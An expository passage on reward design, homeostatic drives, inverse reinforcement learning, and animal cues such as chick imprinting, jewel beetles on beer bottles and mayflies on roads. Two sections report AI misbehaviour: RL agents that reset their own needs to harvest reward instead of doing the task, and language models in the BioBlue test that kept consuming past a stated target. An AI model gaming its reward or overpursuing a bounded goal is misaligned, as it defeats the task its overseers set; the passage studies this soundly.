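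Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, but the penalty had to be about the right size. Some rewards kept agents free of thirst far more of the time, but those agents ate too little because they valued water too highly. The odd-looking reward of 1.0 for being thirsty but not hungry probably matters little, because agents were rarely in that state.

An agent that had to find water by sight would have to learn to recognise it, although the formula for fitness doesn't mention water. A modeller who trained a visual system directly on fitness might conclude that the system didn't need to recognise water, when in fact the agent hadn't lived long enough to learn that doing so was useful.

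In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up by the same group, Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe agents that could get food only by opening boxes. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function penalised the moment of opening a box slightly less than ordinary hunger (−0.01 instead of −0.05), so agents spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes and were ready when food appeared. Singh and colleagues compare this to play, which has no immediate benefit but teaches an animal skills it will need.

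### The learner's limits

With unlimited time in an unchanging world, the thirsty agent would not need a reward for drinking, because Q-learning would eventually find the best behaviour from the fitness-based reward alone. Singh and colleagues cite the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue similarly that an agent that fully understood the world would do best to value only its expected number of descendants, but that one with less understanding can benefit from also valuing steps along the way, such as eating and sex.

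Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested this in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* by varying how far ahead an agent could plan. A simulated bird foraged in three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When it ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The bird could see the worm, but from some squares it had to plan eight steps ahead to foresee eating it.

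With a planning depth of 0, the bird acted at random whatever its reward. At a depth of 8 or more, it behaved optimally when rewarded only for eating, so no other reward could improve on that. At depths in between, rewarding novelty as well as eating helped greatly. Novelty was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. Repeating an action from the previous step scores 0, and repeating one from ten steps ago scores 0.9. In some cases, a bird with this combined reward did at least as well as one that could plan two steps further but was rewarded only for eating.

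The effect was even larger when the bird could plan without limit but could not see the worm until reaching it. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, this bird averaged 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps when eating was its only reward. It expected food where it had found food before, and got stuck. A bird that moved at random ate 60.5. With the best reward, which weighted novelty almost seven times as heavily as eating, the bird ate 408.7.

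An agent with a different limit needed nearly the opposite reward. Sorg and colleagues built a world with a dark room in the middle, where the agent could not tell two neighbouring squares apart. An agent rewarded only for eating kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, because its faulty model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. It ate 0.014 worms per step. The best reward penalised places where the agent's model predicted badly, so the agent took the longer route around the room and ate 0.090 worms per step, almost as much as the best possible agent that avoided the room.

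These results make it unlikely that one reward could serve every animal in a niche. Two species with the same food and predators but different memories or eyesight might need different rewards to reach the same fitness. However, the researchers chose candidate signals, such as novelty, that they expected to help with each limit. The search found the right weights for those signals, not the signals themselves.

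It also needed a formula for fitness and a set of environments before it could begin. A simulated bird's fitness is the number of worms it eats, but a formula for a real bird would have to include everything that affects its descendants.

### Needs with a target

The rewards in these experiments were fixed numbers, but the value of a drink to a real animal depends on how thirsty it is. Keramati and Gutkin derive reward from the state of the body. They describe that state as a list of quantities, such as blood sugar, temperature and water, each with a setpoint at which the body works best. The animal's drive is its overall distance from these setpoints:

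D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

where hᵢ is the current level of quantity i, hᵢ* is its setpoint, and n and m determine how quickly drive grows with distance. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose n = 4 and m = 2, so that with a single need the drive is the square of the deficit. An animal eats 2 units of food:

| Food level before and after | Water deficit | Reward |
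|---|---|---|
| 4 below setpoint, then 2 below | 0 | 12 |
| 2 below, then at setpoint | 0 | 4 |
| 1 below, then 1 above | 0 | 0 |
| At setpoint, then 2 above | 0 | −4 |
| 4 below, then 2 below | 3 | 8.5 |

The same meal is three times as rewarding to the hungriest animal as to one that only needs a snack, and it is punishing to an animal that is already full. Thirst also makes food less rewarding, as the last row shows. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments that fit this, including evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

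They prove that an animal that maximises this reward also minimises its deviations from the setpoints, provided that it discounts later rewards. Without discounting, the total reward is the starting drive minus the final drive, whatever happens in between. Suppose one animal's drive falls from 4 to 0 at once, while another's rises from 4 to 9, stays there for a step and then falls to 0. Both collect 4. If each step's reward counts for 90% as much as it would have one step earlier, the first still collects 4 but the second collects only 2.3, so the animal has a reason to restore its balance quickly.

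Keramati and Gutkin propose that animals estimate the effect of food from its taste and smell, because the body takes time to absorb it. This would explain why thirsty animals in an older experiment learned to peck a key for water in the mouth but not for the same amount put straight into the stomach. It would also explain the appeal of saccharin, which tastes nourishing but contains no calories.

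An animal can keep its body in balance and still have low fitness. A drone bee that never left the hive might stay closer to its setpoints than one that flew out, mated and died. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* also reviews behaviour that has no obvious connection with bodily needs: hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and monkeys will press a bar to look out of a window. Adding a setpoint for novelty could account for such behaviour, but a theory that adds a need for every behaviour becomes as hard to refute as the adaptive stories that Gould and Lewontin criticised.

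Combining all needs into a single drive is also a choice. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, lists an alternative in which a separate sub-agent learns to meet each need, and the sub-agents compete to choose the next action.

Giving an agent a target changes what it should do, even when its body isn't involved. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) describes homeostatic regulation as steering an agent's total reward towards a setpoint instead of making it as large as possible. If the target is 10, a plan that always yields 10 is perfect, while one that yields 0 or 20 with equal probability always misses by 10. An agent that maximised the average would rate the two plans equally. Some researchers hope that such objectives would give artificial agents less reason to behave in extreme ways, because the target limits how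 much reward they should seek.

### Agents that satisfy themselves

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether a limit on reward prevents an agent from exploiting it. The agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world within 640 steps. It received a reward for reaching the goal, and it also had three needs that grew over time: to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Its drive was the sum of the squares of these needs, and it received a reward whenever the drive fell.

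Some agents also had an action that reset all three needs to zero. Agents learned the task in only 2 of 80 training runs with this action, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, they learned in 0 of 20 runs with the action and 20 of 20 without it.

Better behaviour would have earned the failed agents more reward, but the learning algorithm did not find it. An agent could collect at most 0.75 from its needs in an episode, equal to its drive at the start. Metoyer calculated that in all 200 layouts he checked, an agent could collect at least 1.46 by resetting its needs once or twice and reaching the goal. The failed agents stayed close to the 0.75 limit, with their needs low and their actions nearly random.

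A penalty of 0.1 for each reset restored success in all 20 runs, but a penalty of 0.01 did so in only 3. In the first task, with the standard settings, agents with no needs succeeded in 11 of 20 runs, while agents with needs they could reset succeeded in 1. Without the reset action, the needs helped, and agents succeeded in all 20 runs.

This extends what Sorg's experiments showed, because a reward that is sound in theory can still be bad for a particular learner. The evidence comes from two small tasks and one learning algorithm, so it doesn't show that every agent would fail in this way. The agent's needs also affected only its reward, so resetting its need for food-like satisfactions did it no other harm. An animal that stopped feeling hungry would still starve if it didn't eat.

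*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) calls this missing connection "vulnerability", meaning that an agent finds it harder to look after itself as its condition gets worse. The thirsty agent that could not eat is a simple example. When this connection exists, selection tends to act against rewards that animals can easily trigger without meeting the need. It evidently has not removed them all, since well-fed animals will work hard for electrical stimulation of the brain.

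Describing a target to an agent is different from training it on one. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) asked two language models to keep a number near a target for 100 steps. At each step the model chose how much to add, or "consume", and the number also changed by a random amount between −5 and +3, so the model needed to add about 1 per step on average. The model saw separate scores for consumption and for letting the number stray more than 10 from the target, and the penalties for straying were far larger than the benefit of consuming more.

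The models often behaved sensibly for tens of steps, then began to add more and more, even as the penalties grew. In a version with two targets, they sometimes pursued one and neglected the other. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that the models were partly copying their own earlier actions instead of responding to the results.

This is weak evidence about homeostatic objectives in general. The researchers tested only two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both now far out of date. They ran ten trials with each and identified many of the patterns by reading the logs. Some trials went well to the end. Still, the result shows that a model can understand a limited goal and act as though more were always better.

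### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Biologists can watch an animal but can't observe its reward function, so they usually have to infer the reward from the behaviour. They can use inverse reinforcement learning to search for a reward that would make the recorded behaviour a good choice. The researcher has to specify what the animal can sense, what it can do and how its actions change its situation. An algorithm then adjusts the reward until the behaviour it predicts resembles the recorded behaviour.

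Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, applied the method to *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. The worms can remember the temperature at which they grew up. On a surface that is warmer at one end, they tend to seek that temperature if they had food at it and avoid it if they starved.

*Integrating inverse reinforcement learning into data-driven mechanistic computational models* describes how researchers filmed the worms and extracted hundreds of individual paths. They described each worm's situation by the current temperature and its gradient, and inferred how rewarding each combination was. Worms from different conditions followed different strategies, in agreement with what biologists already knew.

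That agreement is a useful check on the method, but the choice of variables determined what it could find. A reward defined only over temperature can't show that a worm seeks warmth because warmth once went with food, which is what its fitness depends on. Similarly, a perfect analysis of the hungry and thirsty agent would correctly find that it values water, but it would be wrong to take this as a description of the agent's fitness.

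The inferred reward can also change with the animal's condition. Ashwood and colleagues studied mice in a maze and found rewards that varied over time, with different patterns in water-deprived mice and mice that had not been deprived. A theory based on bodily needs would predict this, and a method that assumed one fixed reward could have missed it.

### Several rewards for one behaviour

Imagine a worm that can be in a cold, a mild or a warm place, in that order. At each step it can stay or move to a neighbouring place, and it receives the reward for wherever it ends up. Researchers see that it always goes to the warm place and stays there. If each later step counts for 90% of the one before, all four of these rewards make that the best behaviour:

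| Reward | Cold | Mild | Warm | Best place if the warm one is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | Either |
| B | −1 | −1 | 0 | Either |
| C | 0 | 1 | 2 | Mild |
| D | 1 | 0 | 2 | Cold |

More recordings of the same worm in the same dish would not distinguish the four rewards, because they all predict the same path from every starting point. Blocking the warm place would distinguish C from D, and both from the other two. Changing the animal's options is therefore more informative than filming its usual behaviour for longer.

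A and B differ only by a constant, and Singh and colleagues point out that adding a constant to every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged. This is true for the worm in the example, which lives for ever, but the constant matters for real animals, which die. If the worm could die, and death brought no further reward or penalty, reward B, unlike reward A, would favour dying early whenever the warm place was out of reach.

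The conclusion also depends on how far ahead the worm looks. Under reward D, a worm in the cold place must give up 1 unit now to get 2 units per step later. If each later step counts for only 40% of the one before, staying in the cold is worth about 1.7 and leaving is worth about 1.3, so the worm should stay. Researchers who see it leave can rule out reward D if they assume it is this short-sighted, but not if they assume it plans further ahead.

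Mistaken assumptions about an animal's abilities can be more misleading than this. The agent that kept walking in and out of the dark room was rewarded only for eating worms. An observer who assumed that it had an accurate map might conclude that it kept returning to the doorway because it liked the dark, mistaking a fault in its knowledge for a preference.

Researchers need independent evidence about what an animal can see and remember before they infer what it wants from its behaviour. A frog may ignore a motionless insect because it is not interested or because it cannot pick the insect out from the background.

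### Inferring what a neuron is for

Theories of what a sensory neuron is for have a similar problem, because they also infer what selection favoured from what researchers can observe. Młynarski describes three ways such a theory can explain why neighbouring cells in the retina differ, and only one of them involves different objectives.

Ganglion cells might do different jobs. After a change in contrast, some become less responsive and others more responsive. Młynarski and Ann Hermundstad showed in 2021 that model cells reproduce both patterns if they differ in how they balance encoding each stimulus accurately against detecting that the surroundings have changed. These two aims often conflict, and a cell can balance them in any proportion.

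But cells with the same job can also differ because they receive different light, as cells viewing the dim and bright halves of the visual field do, or because each encodes what its neighbours leave out. A difference between two cells is therefore not enough to show that selection favoured different things in each.

Even a close match with a theory needs a comparison, since a cell might resemble the predicted optimum by chance. Młynarski and other colleagues proposed a statistical test in 2021. It assigns each possible setting θ of a cell the probability

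P(θ) ∝ e^(βU(θ))

where U is how well that setting serves the proposed objective, and β measures how strongly real cells are concentrated near the best settings. If β is 0, every setting is equally likely and the objective explains nothing. If β is 3, a setting with a score of 1 is about 20 times as likely as one with a score of 0. Researchers estimate β from recordings and check whether they can rule out 0. The theory no longer has to claim that cells are perfect, only that they are better than chance, and by an amount that someone can measure.

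The test's result depends on which settings count as possible. Suppose a cell's width could take 100 values, and a recorded cell has the fifth best. A width picked at random would do that well 5% of the time. If the researcher adds 900 useless widths that no cell could develop, the figure drops to 0.5%, though the cell is the same. Gould and Lewontin's complaint that biologists ignore the limits on what can evolve therefore also applies to the test. Recording more cells from the same animal adds less evidence than it seems to, because the cells share genes and a history of development and are not independent trials.

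A high β for one objective doesn't rule out another objective that favours similar settings. The food code and the error-penalty code predict the same response curve for the blowfly, so no statistical test could distinguish them using that curve alone. Researchers would need conditions in which the two objectives predict different responses, for example by raising flies where high contrast is no longer associated with food.

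## Visual cues that stand in for goals: chicks, beetles, mayflies and frogs

Raising flies where contrast no longer predicts food would be difficult, but people have accidentally run similar experiments on other insects. Some beer bottles resemble a beetle's mate and some roads resemble a mayfly's stream, and the insects' responses to them show which visible features they rely on. Selection can only preserve responses to cues that went with success in the past, such as a colour, shape or way of moving; it cannot give an animal a description of fitness. These cues often work well, and newly hatched chicks use them to find something to follow.

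### What a chick follows

Chicks and goslings can walk soon after hatching, so they need to identify their mother quickly and stay near her. They do this through filial imprinting. *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects* describes this as a learning process that restricts a young animal's social behaviour to a particular individual or object. The zoologist Konrad Lorenz showed that geese hatched in an incubator imprinted on the first moving thing they saw within 36 hours of hatching. *Attraction to Motion* (2005) recounts that when the goslings saw Lorenz first, they imprinted on his boots.

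*Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns* (Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato, 2005) describes how chicks hatched in darkness responded to animations made only of moving points of light. The chicks preferred to approach points that moved like a walking animal, whether a hen or a cat.

The built-in attraction is partly separate from what the chick learns. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* reviews experiments in which researchers destroyed a region of the chick's forebrain called the IMM. The damage largely eliminated a learned preference for a coloured box or cylinder, but only partly eliminated a preference for a stuffed jungle fowl, which resembles the chicken's presumed ancestor. Researchers then showed chicks pieces of the stuffed bird in various arrangements. The attraction depended on features of the head or neck, which later work narrowed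 to the arrangement of the eyes and mouth.

These cues are crude, and a chick that relied on any one of them would make many mistakes. According to *When shapes are more than shapes*, two-day-old chicks that had never seen a face preferred images of human faces to scrambled versions. But eyes can also be a sign of danger, and *Origins of Knowledge* notes that eye-like shapes can make chickens freeze as they would before a predator.

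Elisabetta Versace and Benjamin de Bivort proposed in 2026 that inexperienced animals combine several weak biases. Queen Mary University of London's *Unsupervised strategies for naive animals* reports that this reduces false alarms in their model. For example, suppose a hen displays each of three cues 80% of the time, other objects display each one 30% of the time, and the cues are independent. A chick that follows anything with one particular cue accepts 80% of hens and 30% of other objects. Requiring at least two of the three cues could reduce false alarms, because the chick would then accept about 90% of hens and 22% of other objects.

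The predispositions also differ between the sexes. In *Innate sensitivity to face-to-face biological motion*, Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues (2024) found that inexperienced female chicks preferred a pair of walking hens that faced each other to a pair that faced away from each other. Males showed no preference, which the researchers expected because male chickens are less motivated to seek company.

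In a farmyard or a forest, the first large moving thing with a head that a chick sees is usually its mother. Selection therefore only had to produce chicks that start learning from roughly the right object, and did not need to give them a detailed inborn picture of a hen.

### One object for a whole week

Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University tests how much a chick can learn from that first object. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Wood hatched 35 chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a chamber with screens on two walls. For the first week, the only object each chick saw was a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds.

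In the second week, one screen showed the familiar object, usually from a new angle, and the other showed an unfamiliar object. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time with the familiar object. The chicks recognised it from all 11 new ranges of viewpoint. They succeeded even when, pixel by pixel, the new view differed more from what they had seen before than the unfamiliar object did.

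To test whether a network could learn this from the same surroundings, Pandey and colleagues built a virtual copy of the chamber and recorded 10,000 images from a moving camera in each of the experiment's four versions. They trained convolutional networks on these images without labels. They then trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two objects using the networks' output, and tested it on viewpoints it had not trained on. Networks trained by five different methods scored between 68.5% and 82.6%, where guessing would score 50%.

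Some of this ability came from the networks' structure. A 10-layer network scored 60.1% before training and 88.9% after, while a 34-layer network rose from 76.1% to 80.3%. Built-in structure can therefore replace some learning, as it did in the models of mouse vision.

Transformers are a harder test because they have less built in. Unlike a convolutional network, a transformer does not start with the assumption that nearby parts of an image belong together. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, trained transformers to give similar representations to images that occurred close together in time. For the image at time t, training reduced the quantity

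−log { [ e^(sim(zₜ, zₜ₊₁)/τ) + e^(sim(zₜ, zₜ₊₂)/τ) ] / Σₖ e^(sim(zₜ, zₖ)/τ) }

where z is the network's representation of an image, sim is the similarity of two representations, and τ, set to 0.5, controls how sharply the formula separates similar from dissimilar images. The sum covers the other images in the training batch. The quantity falls when an image becomes more similar to the next two, which cover about 300 milliseconds in all, and less similar to the rest.

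This objective is itself a proxy. It is not defined in terms of objects, but what an animal sees now is usually the same thing it saw a moment ago, from a slightly different angle. Transformers trained this way on 80,000 images matched the chicks. Pandey and colleagues argue that this is a fair amount of experience, since an animal that learned from ten images a second and slept half the time would process about 430,000 on its first day.

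The comparison is less equal than it sounds, because the classifier received labelled images of both objects, whereas a chick had seen only one of them before the tests began. The researchers partly addressed this by switching to a classifier that used no labels, and the score stayed above chance. But a chick's score also depended on its being motivated to approach the object, while the network, with either classifier, only had to represent the two objects differently.

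*A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) tested artificial agents raised in virtual chambers. The agents learned by reinforcement and had a built-in motivation. Unlike the chicks, only some of them imprinted successfully, and their imprinting was rudimentary. Their behaviour also varied far more than the chicks' did. Learning to recognise an object is evidently not enough to make an agent follow it.

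### Colour, shape and views of the world

A chick might also recognise its object by the wrong feature. In a chamber containing only a red object, for example, it could identify the object by colour alone. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*, tested whether networks group new objects by colour or by shape. Untrained transformers grouped them by colour, but after training on simulated views from a chamber with one rotating object, all but the smallest grouped them by shape.

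The change depended on how the virtual chick moved. When the researchers shuffled the images, or removed head movements or the views seen while moving between places, the transformers mostly failed to develop robust shape perception. Convolutional networks did not need such varied views and failed only when the images were shuffled.

The transformers' training also included artificial changes to the images, such as random shifts in colour, that a chick does not obviously experience. Altering the colours makes colour a less reliable cue, so the designers had in effect steered the network towards using shape. In separate tests on video from cameras worn by people, transformers continued to group objects by colour unless the researchers shifted the colours or turned some images grey. Pandey and colleagues found that a simulated eye with colour vision only in the centre could have the same effect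 as these changes, but they modelled it on a human eye, not a chick's.

Failures that chicks and networks share are more informative than shared successes, since many different systems can succeed at an easy task. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* (2024) reports that chicks raised with a single virtual object recognised it if it had surfaces, but not if it was a line drawing. *Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains* applies the same kind of test to networks. According to Pandey and colleagues' summary of such comparisons, transformers reproduce the chicks' pattern of successes and failures, but convolutional networks do not.

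Developing eyes produce waves of spontaneous activity before hatching or birth, so a newborn's visual system has already had some training before it first receives light. In the newest study, *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) gave transformers simulated prenatal experience and report that the models organised themselves in a similar way to newborn visual systems. If this is right, some of what looks like inherited visual knowledge in a dark-reared chick could come from learning inside the egg. Most of these comparisons come from one laboratory, so other laboratories need to test them.

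### Beetles on beer bottles

Imprinting works because the built-in cues only have to start the process. Male Australian jewel beetles have a harder problem because they have to find a female from the air and respond at once. Australian Geographic's *Australia’s beer-loving jewel beetle* describes *Julodimorpha bakewelli* as a glossy, golden-brown beetle about 4 cm long. The males fly a metre or two above the ground, looking for the large, flightless females.

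In September 1981, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz were working near Dongara in Western Australia when they saw male beetles trying to mate with discarded 375 ml beer bottles, known locally as stubbies. According to *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013), by the American public broadcasters KUNC and WGBH, they then placed four bottles side by side on open ground, and two attracted beetles within 30 minutes. They saw six males mount bottles. All six stayed until the researchers removed them, including one that ants were biting on the genitals.

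Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, suggested that the males responded to the colour of the bottles and to light reflected from small bumps on the glass. A female's wing cases are also brown, shiny and bumpy. Beer was not the attraction, because the bottles were long dry and the males did not gather at the open end. Gwynne and Rentz's explanation is plausible, but the trial with four stubbies could not separate the effect of colour from that of the bumps. That would require smooth brown bottles and bumpy bottles of other colours.

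Writers often use the beetle as an example of a supernormal stimulus, an artificial or exaggerated object that provokes a stronger response than the natural one it resembles. Van Den Berg (2021) calls the males' drive to mate with a bottle "supernormal" in *This beetle’s misplaced affection has deadly consequences*. The roadside trial shows that males found a bottle attractive enough to mount, but not that they found it more attractive than a female. To test that, a researcher would have to offer males both at once.

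A supernormal response is nevertheless easy to explain. Suppose females range from 3.5 to 4.5 cm long and larger ones lay more eggs. A male could prefer females close to 4.5 cm, or he could prefer the largest brown, shiny object in view. Both rules lead to the same choice among any group of females, so selection cannot favour one over the other. They lead to different choices only when something much larger appears, such as a bottle.

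### Asphalt and the light from a stream

Mayflies grow up in water and live as winged adults for a day or two. In that time they mate above the water, and the females lay their eggs on its surface. Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, watched six species beside a mountain creek near Budapest. Every year, many mayflies swarmed over the nearby road and laid their eggs on it, even when it was dry. Each female carries 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and none survive on asphalt.

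Like many other water insects, mayflies find water by the polarisation of light. Light waves vibrate at right angles to their direction of travel, and sunlight contains vibrations in all of these orientations. When it reflects from a smooth surface such as water, the horizontal vibrations predominate. If H and V are the intensities of the horizontally and vertically polarised light, the degree of polarisation is

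d = (H − V) / (H + V)

Suppose a glossy black surface reflects 9 units of horizontally polarised light (H) and 1 unit of vertically polarised light (V), so d is 0.8. A glossy white surface may reflect the same light from its top layer but also scatter 40 units of each from the material underneath. Then H is 49, V is 41 and d falls to about 0.09. The white surface is much brighter but, by this measure, much less like water.

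To test which cue mattered, the researchers laid sheets of different materials on the road, each 1 metre by 2 metres, half a metre apart. They changed the order of the sheets at random. Several times each evening, they counted the mayflies that landed on a 10 cm by 10 cm square of each sheet in 30 seconds. The table shows the total landings for each evening.

| Evening and species | Number of counts | Shiny black plastic | Other surfaces |
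|---|---|---|---|
| 23 May 1996, *Rhithrogena semicolorata* | 14 | 530 | Shiny white plastic 10; aluminium foil 4 |
| 3 June 1996, *Epeorus silvicola* | 8 | 117 | Shiny white plastic 2; aluminium foil 0 |
| 17 June 1996, *Rhithrogena semicolorata* | 10 | 217 | Slightly shiny black cloth 38; matt white cloth 3 |
| 6 May 1997, *Epeorus silvicola* | 5 | 241 | Matt black cloth 1; matt white cloth 0 |

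The same insect may have landed more than once, but the differences are far too large for that to matter. Neither shininess nor darkness alone attracted mayflies, since they ignored the foil and the white plastic, and only one landed on the matt black cloth. The slightly shiny black cloth, which polarised light weakly, attracted a few. Warmth cannot explain the choice, because all the test surfaces were at the same temperature.

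This is much stronger evidence than the beetle trial because it separates the cue from other features that normally accompany it. It is also consistent with the mayflies' behaviour at the road, where they gathered over the smoothest and darkest patches and females that reached the edge of a patch turned back. The open sky above the road probably helped attract them too, since mating swarms require it and trees shaded most of the creek.

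Female mayflies often touched the dry asphalt several times before laying their eggs, yet still treated it as water. For thousands of generations, a surface that polarised light as the asphalt did was almost always wet, so a female that checked more carefully would have gained little.

Roads can also draw mayflies away from water. *How can Asphalt Roads Extend the Range of In Situ Polarized Light* (Egri, Pereszlényi and colleagues, 2017) describes how females of *Ephemera danica*, one of the six species at the creek near Budapest, fly upstream after swarming over the water. Where a bridge crosses the creek, they can follow the road instead. Science News' *Confused mayflies wreak havoc on a Pennsylvania bridge* reports a similar problem on a bridge with street lamps, where light reflected from the road resembled the polarised light of the river.

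### When a trap harms a population

Biologists call such a road an ecological trap, a place that animals choose because its cues once indicated good conditions, although they do worse there than in other places they could have chosen. The mayfly counts compare only dry surfaces, so they show that the road attracts mayflies but not that mayflies prefer it to the creek. A road that is only as attractive as water can still be a trap, but one that mayflies prefer is more dangerous.

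A trap can kill many individuals without reducing the population. Only two of a mayfly's thousands of eggs need to reach adulthood and breed to keep numbers steady. If the stream has food for only a limited number of young, eggs lost on the road may be ones whose young would have starved anyway. The loss matters once it exceeds this surplus. Let R be the number of breeding daughters that a female leaves, on average, if she lays in an uncrowded stream, and let q be the share of females that lay on the road. The population can recover from low numbers only if

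R(1 − q) > 1

If R is 1.5 and a fifth of the females use the road, each generation is still 1.2 times as large as the last. If two fifths use it, each generation is 0.9 times as large as the last, and about 35% of the population remains after ten generations.

The outcome also depends on whether q changes as the animals become rarer. Animals that use a poor site only when better ones are full will stop using it as their numbers fall, but those that prefer it will keep choosing it, and the trap may have room for an entire small population. Kriska and colleagues did not estimate what share of the creek's mayflies laid on the road, so their study does not show that the road caused a decline. They note that pollution and habitat destruction also threaten mayflies.

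Jewel beetles are different because the trap catches males. If three males in ten waste their time on bottles, the other seven may still fertilise every female, leaving the next generation no smaller. The bottles would harm the population only if males became so scarce that some females went unmated. Selection on the males could still be strong, because a male fathers no offspring while he is on a bottle.

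### Learning a better cue

An animal can learn to ignore a misleading cue only if it survives the mistake, notices the result and gets another chance. A female mayfly that has laid her eggs on a road does not get another chance to lay. A male beetle could in principle learn from an unsuccessful mating, but the males on the bottles did not leave by themselves.

Learning can also make an error permanent. A gosling that has imprinted on a pair of boots has learned what its cues directed it to learn, and it cannot tell from the boots that they are the wrong object. Wood began his tests after a week because the critical period for imprinting had closed by then. Some of a chick's expectations also resist contrary experience. *Wood's new preprint on object permanence* discusses an experiment on whether chicks expect a hidden object to go on existing, an expectation that the experiment's title calls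 "robust against opposing evidence".

Selection can correct a misleading response to a cue over generations if some animals already respond differently and their offspring inherit the difference. Suppose that one female in 1,000 of the declining mayflies in the example above always avoids the road and has daughters that do the same. Her line grows by half in each generation while the others shrink by a tenth. The population falls to about 40% of its original size after 11 generations and then recovers. If no female avoids the road, selection cannot correct the response. In a small population, the few females that avoid it may die out by chance.

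The new response also has to be better than the old one. A mayfly that ignored polarised light would avoid the road but might not find the creek. It would need another cue to distinguish the two, such as wetness when it touches the surface. Several weak cues have an advantage over a single strong one here, because an object that matches one of them by accident will often fail to match the others.

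People can sometimes remove the misleading cue instead. Later stubby beer bottles were mostly darker and lacked the bumps around the base, so they presumably attract fewer beetles. A rougher, paler road surface would polarise less light and should attract fewer mayflies.

### What the frog's eye detects

A mayfly on a road may be mistaking asphalt for water, or it may be correctly detecting polarised light that no longer comes from water. Philosophers have argued for decades about the same choice of interpretation, using a frog as their example.

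In 1959, Jerome Lettvin and colleagues reported that some fibres in the frog's optic nerve respond strongly when a small dark object moves through part of the frog's view. The frog turns towards such an object and snaps at it. Usually it catches an insect, but it will also snap at a pellet. A real frog's goals are not written down anywhere, unlike the payoffs that programmers specified for the simulated salinity-seeking frog.

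Many philosophers try to answer the question with a teleological theory, which holds that what a mental state represents depends on its biological function, usually understood as what selection favoured it for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* reviews these theories. Under each proposed answer, the frog counts as making a mistake in different cases.

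| What the signal represents | Frog snaps at a pellet | Frog snaps at a fly with no food value |
|---|---|---|
| A fly | Mistake | Correct |
| Frog food | Mistake | Mistake |
| Something small, dark and moving | Correct | Correct |

Fred Dretske proposed that a signal represents whatever it has the function of indicating. In his strict sense, a signal indicates a condition if the condition is certain to hold whenever the signal occurs, given suitable background circumstances. He recognised that a signal's function can be unclear, as in bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets normally guide the bacteria down to the oxygen-free sediment they need, but someone with a bar magnet can lead them up to their deaths. The bacteria's magnets have then failed if their function is to indicate where there is no oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field.

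Dretske's first solution was to require learning. An animal that can keep learning new ways to detect food has no fixed list of cues that it could be representing instead of food. On this view, selection history alone does not determine a single goal for a simple creature with one built-in cue. The philosopher Barry Loewer objected that the animal stops learning when it dies, so the list is finite. Dretske later dropped learning as a requirement for representation in general, which left the problem unsolved for inherited senses.

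Ruth Millikan looked instead at the systems that use the signal. The frog's prey-catching system survived selection because snapping sometimes fed the frog, which happened only when food was there. She concluded that the signal represents frog food. This picks out one goal, and by the same reasoning the mayfly represents the road as water. But a frog gained nothing from an infected fly, or from any fly if a crow was about to eat the frog. Critics argue that her theory would have to include these conditions in what the signal represents.

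Paul Pietroski raises a different objection, using imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation allows them to see red, which they enjoy, so every morning they climb a hill to look at something red. This happens to keep them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the signal that red triggers in a kimu means that there are fewer snorf in this direction, although the kimu may never have seen a snorf. Pietroski points out that if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would eagerly walk towards it. Millikan accepts this consequence of her theory and argues that what a signal represents need not be what causes it.

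Karen Neander argued that a visual signal represents whatever the visual system was selected for responding to. A frog's eye cannot respond to nutritional value, so it cannot have been selected for doing so. The signal therefore represents something small, dark and moving. On this account, a frog with damage to a brain region called the thalamus makes a mistake when it tries to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs, because they are not small, dark and moving. But a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet has seen it correctly, and so has a mayfly that responds to the road. The benefit of a response explains why it evolved, but is not part of what the animal sees.

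Jerry Fodor thought this approach would fail because selection could not distinguish snapping at flies from snapping at small dark moving things. If the two always occurred together in the frog's pond, snapping at one was as useful as snapping at the other. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but selection favoured them because they pump blood, since only the pumping helped animals survive.

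This reply works for the heart but not for the frog. Detecting small dark objects helped the frog catch them, catching them provided food, and food helped the frog reproduce. Every step contributed to selection, so none is an accidental by-product like the heart's thump. Choosing one step as the goal therefore requires a rule beyond the selection history, and Millikan and Neander supply different rules. Nicholas Agar combined the steps and proposed that the frog represents small, dark, moving food.

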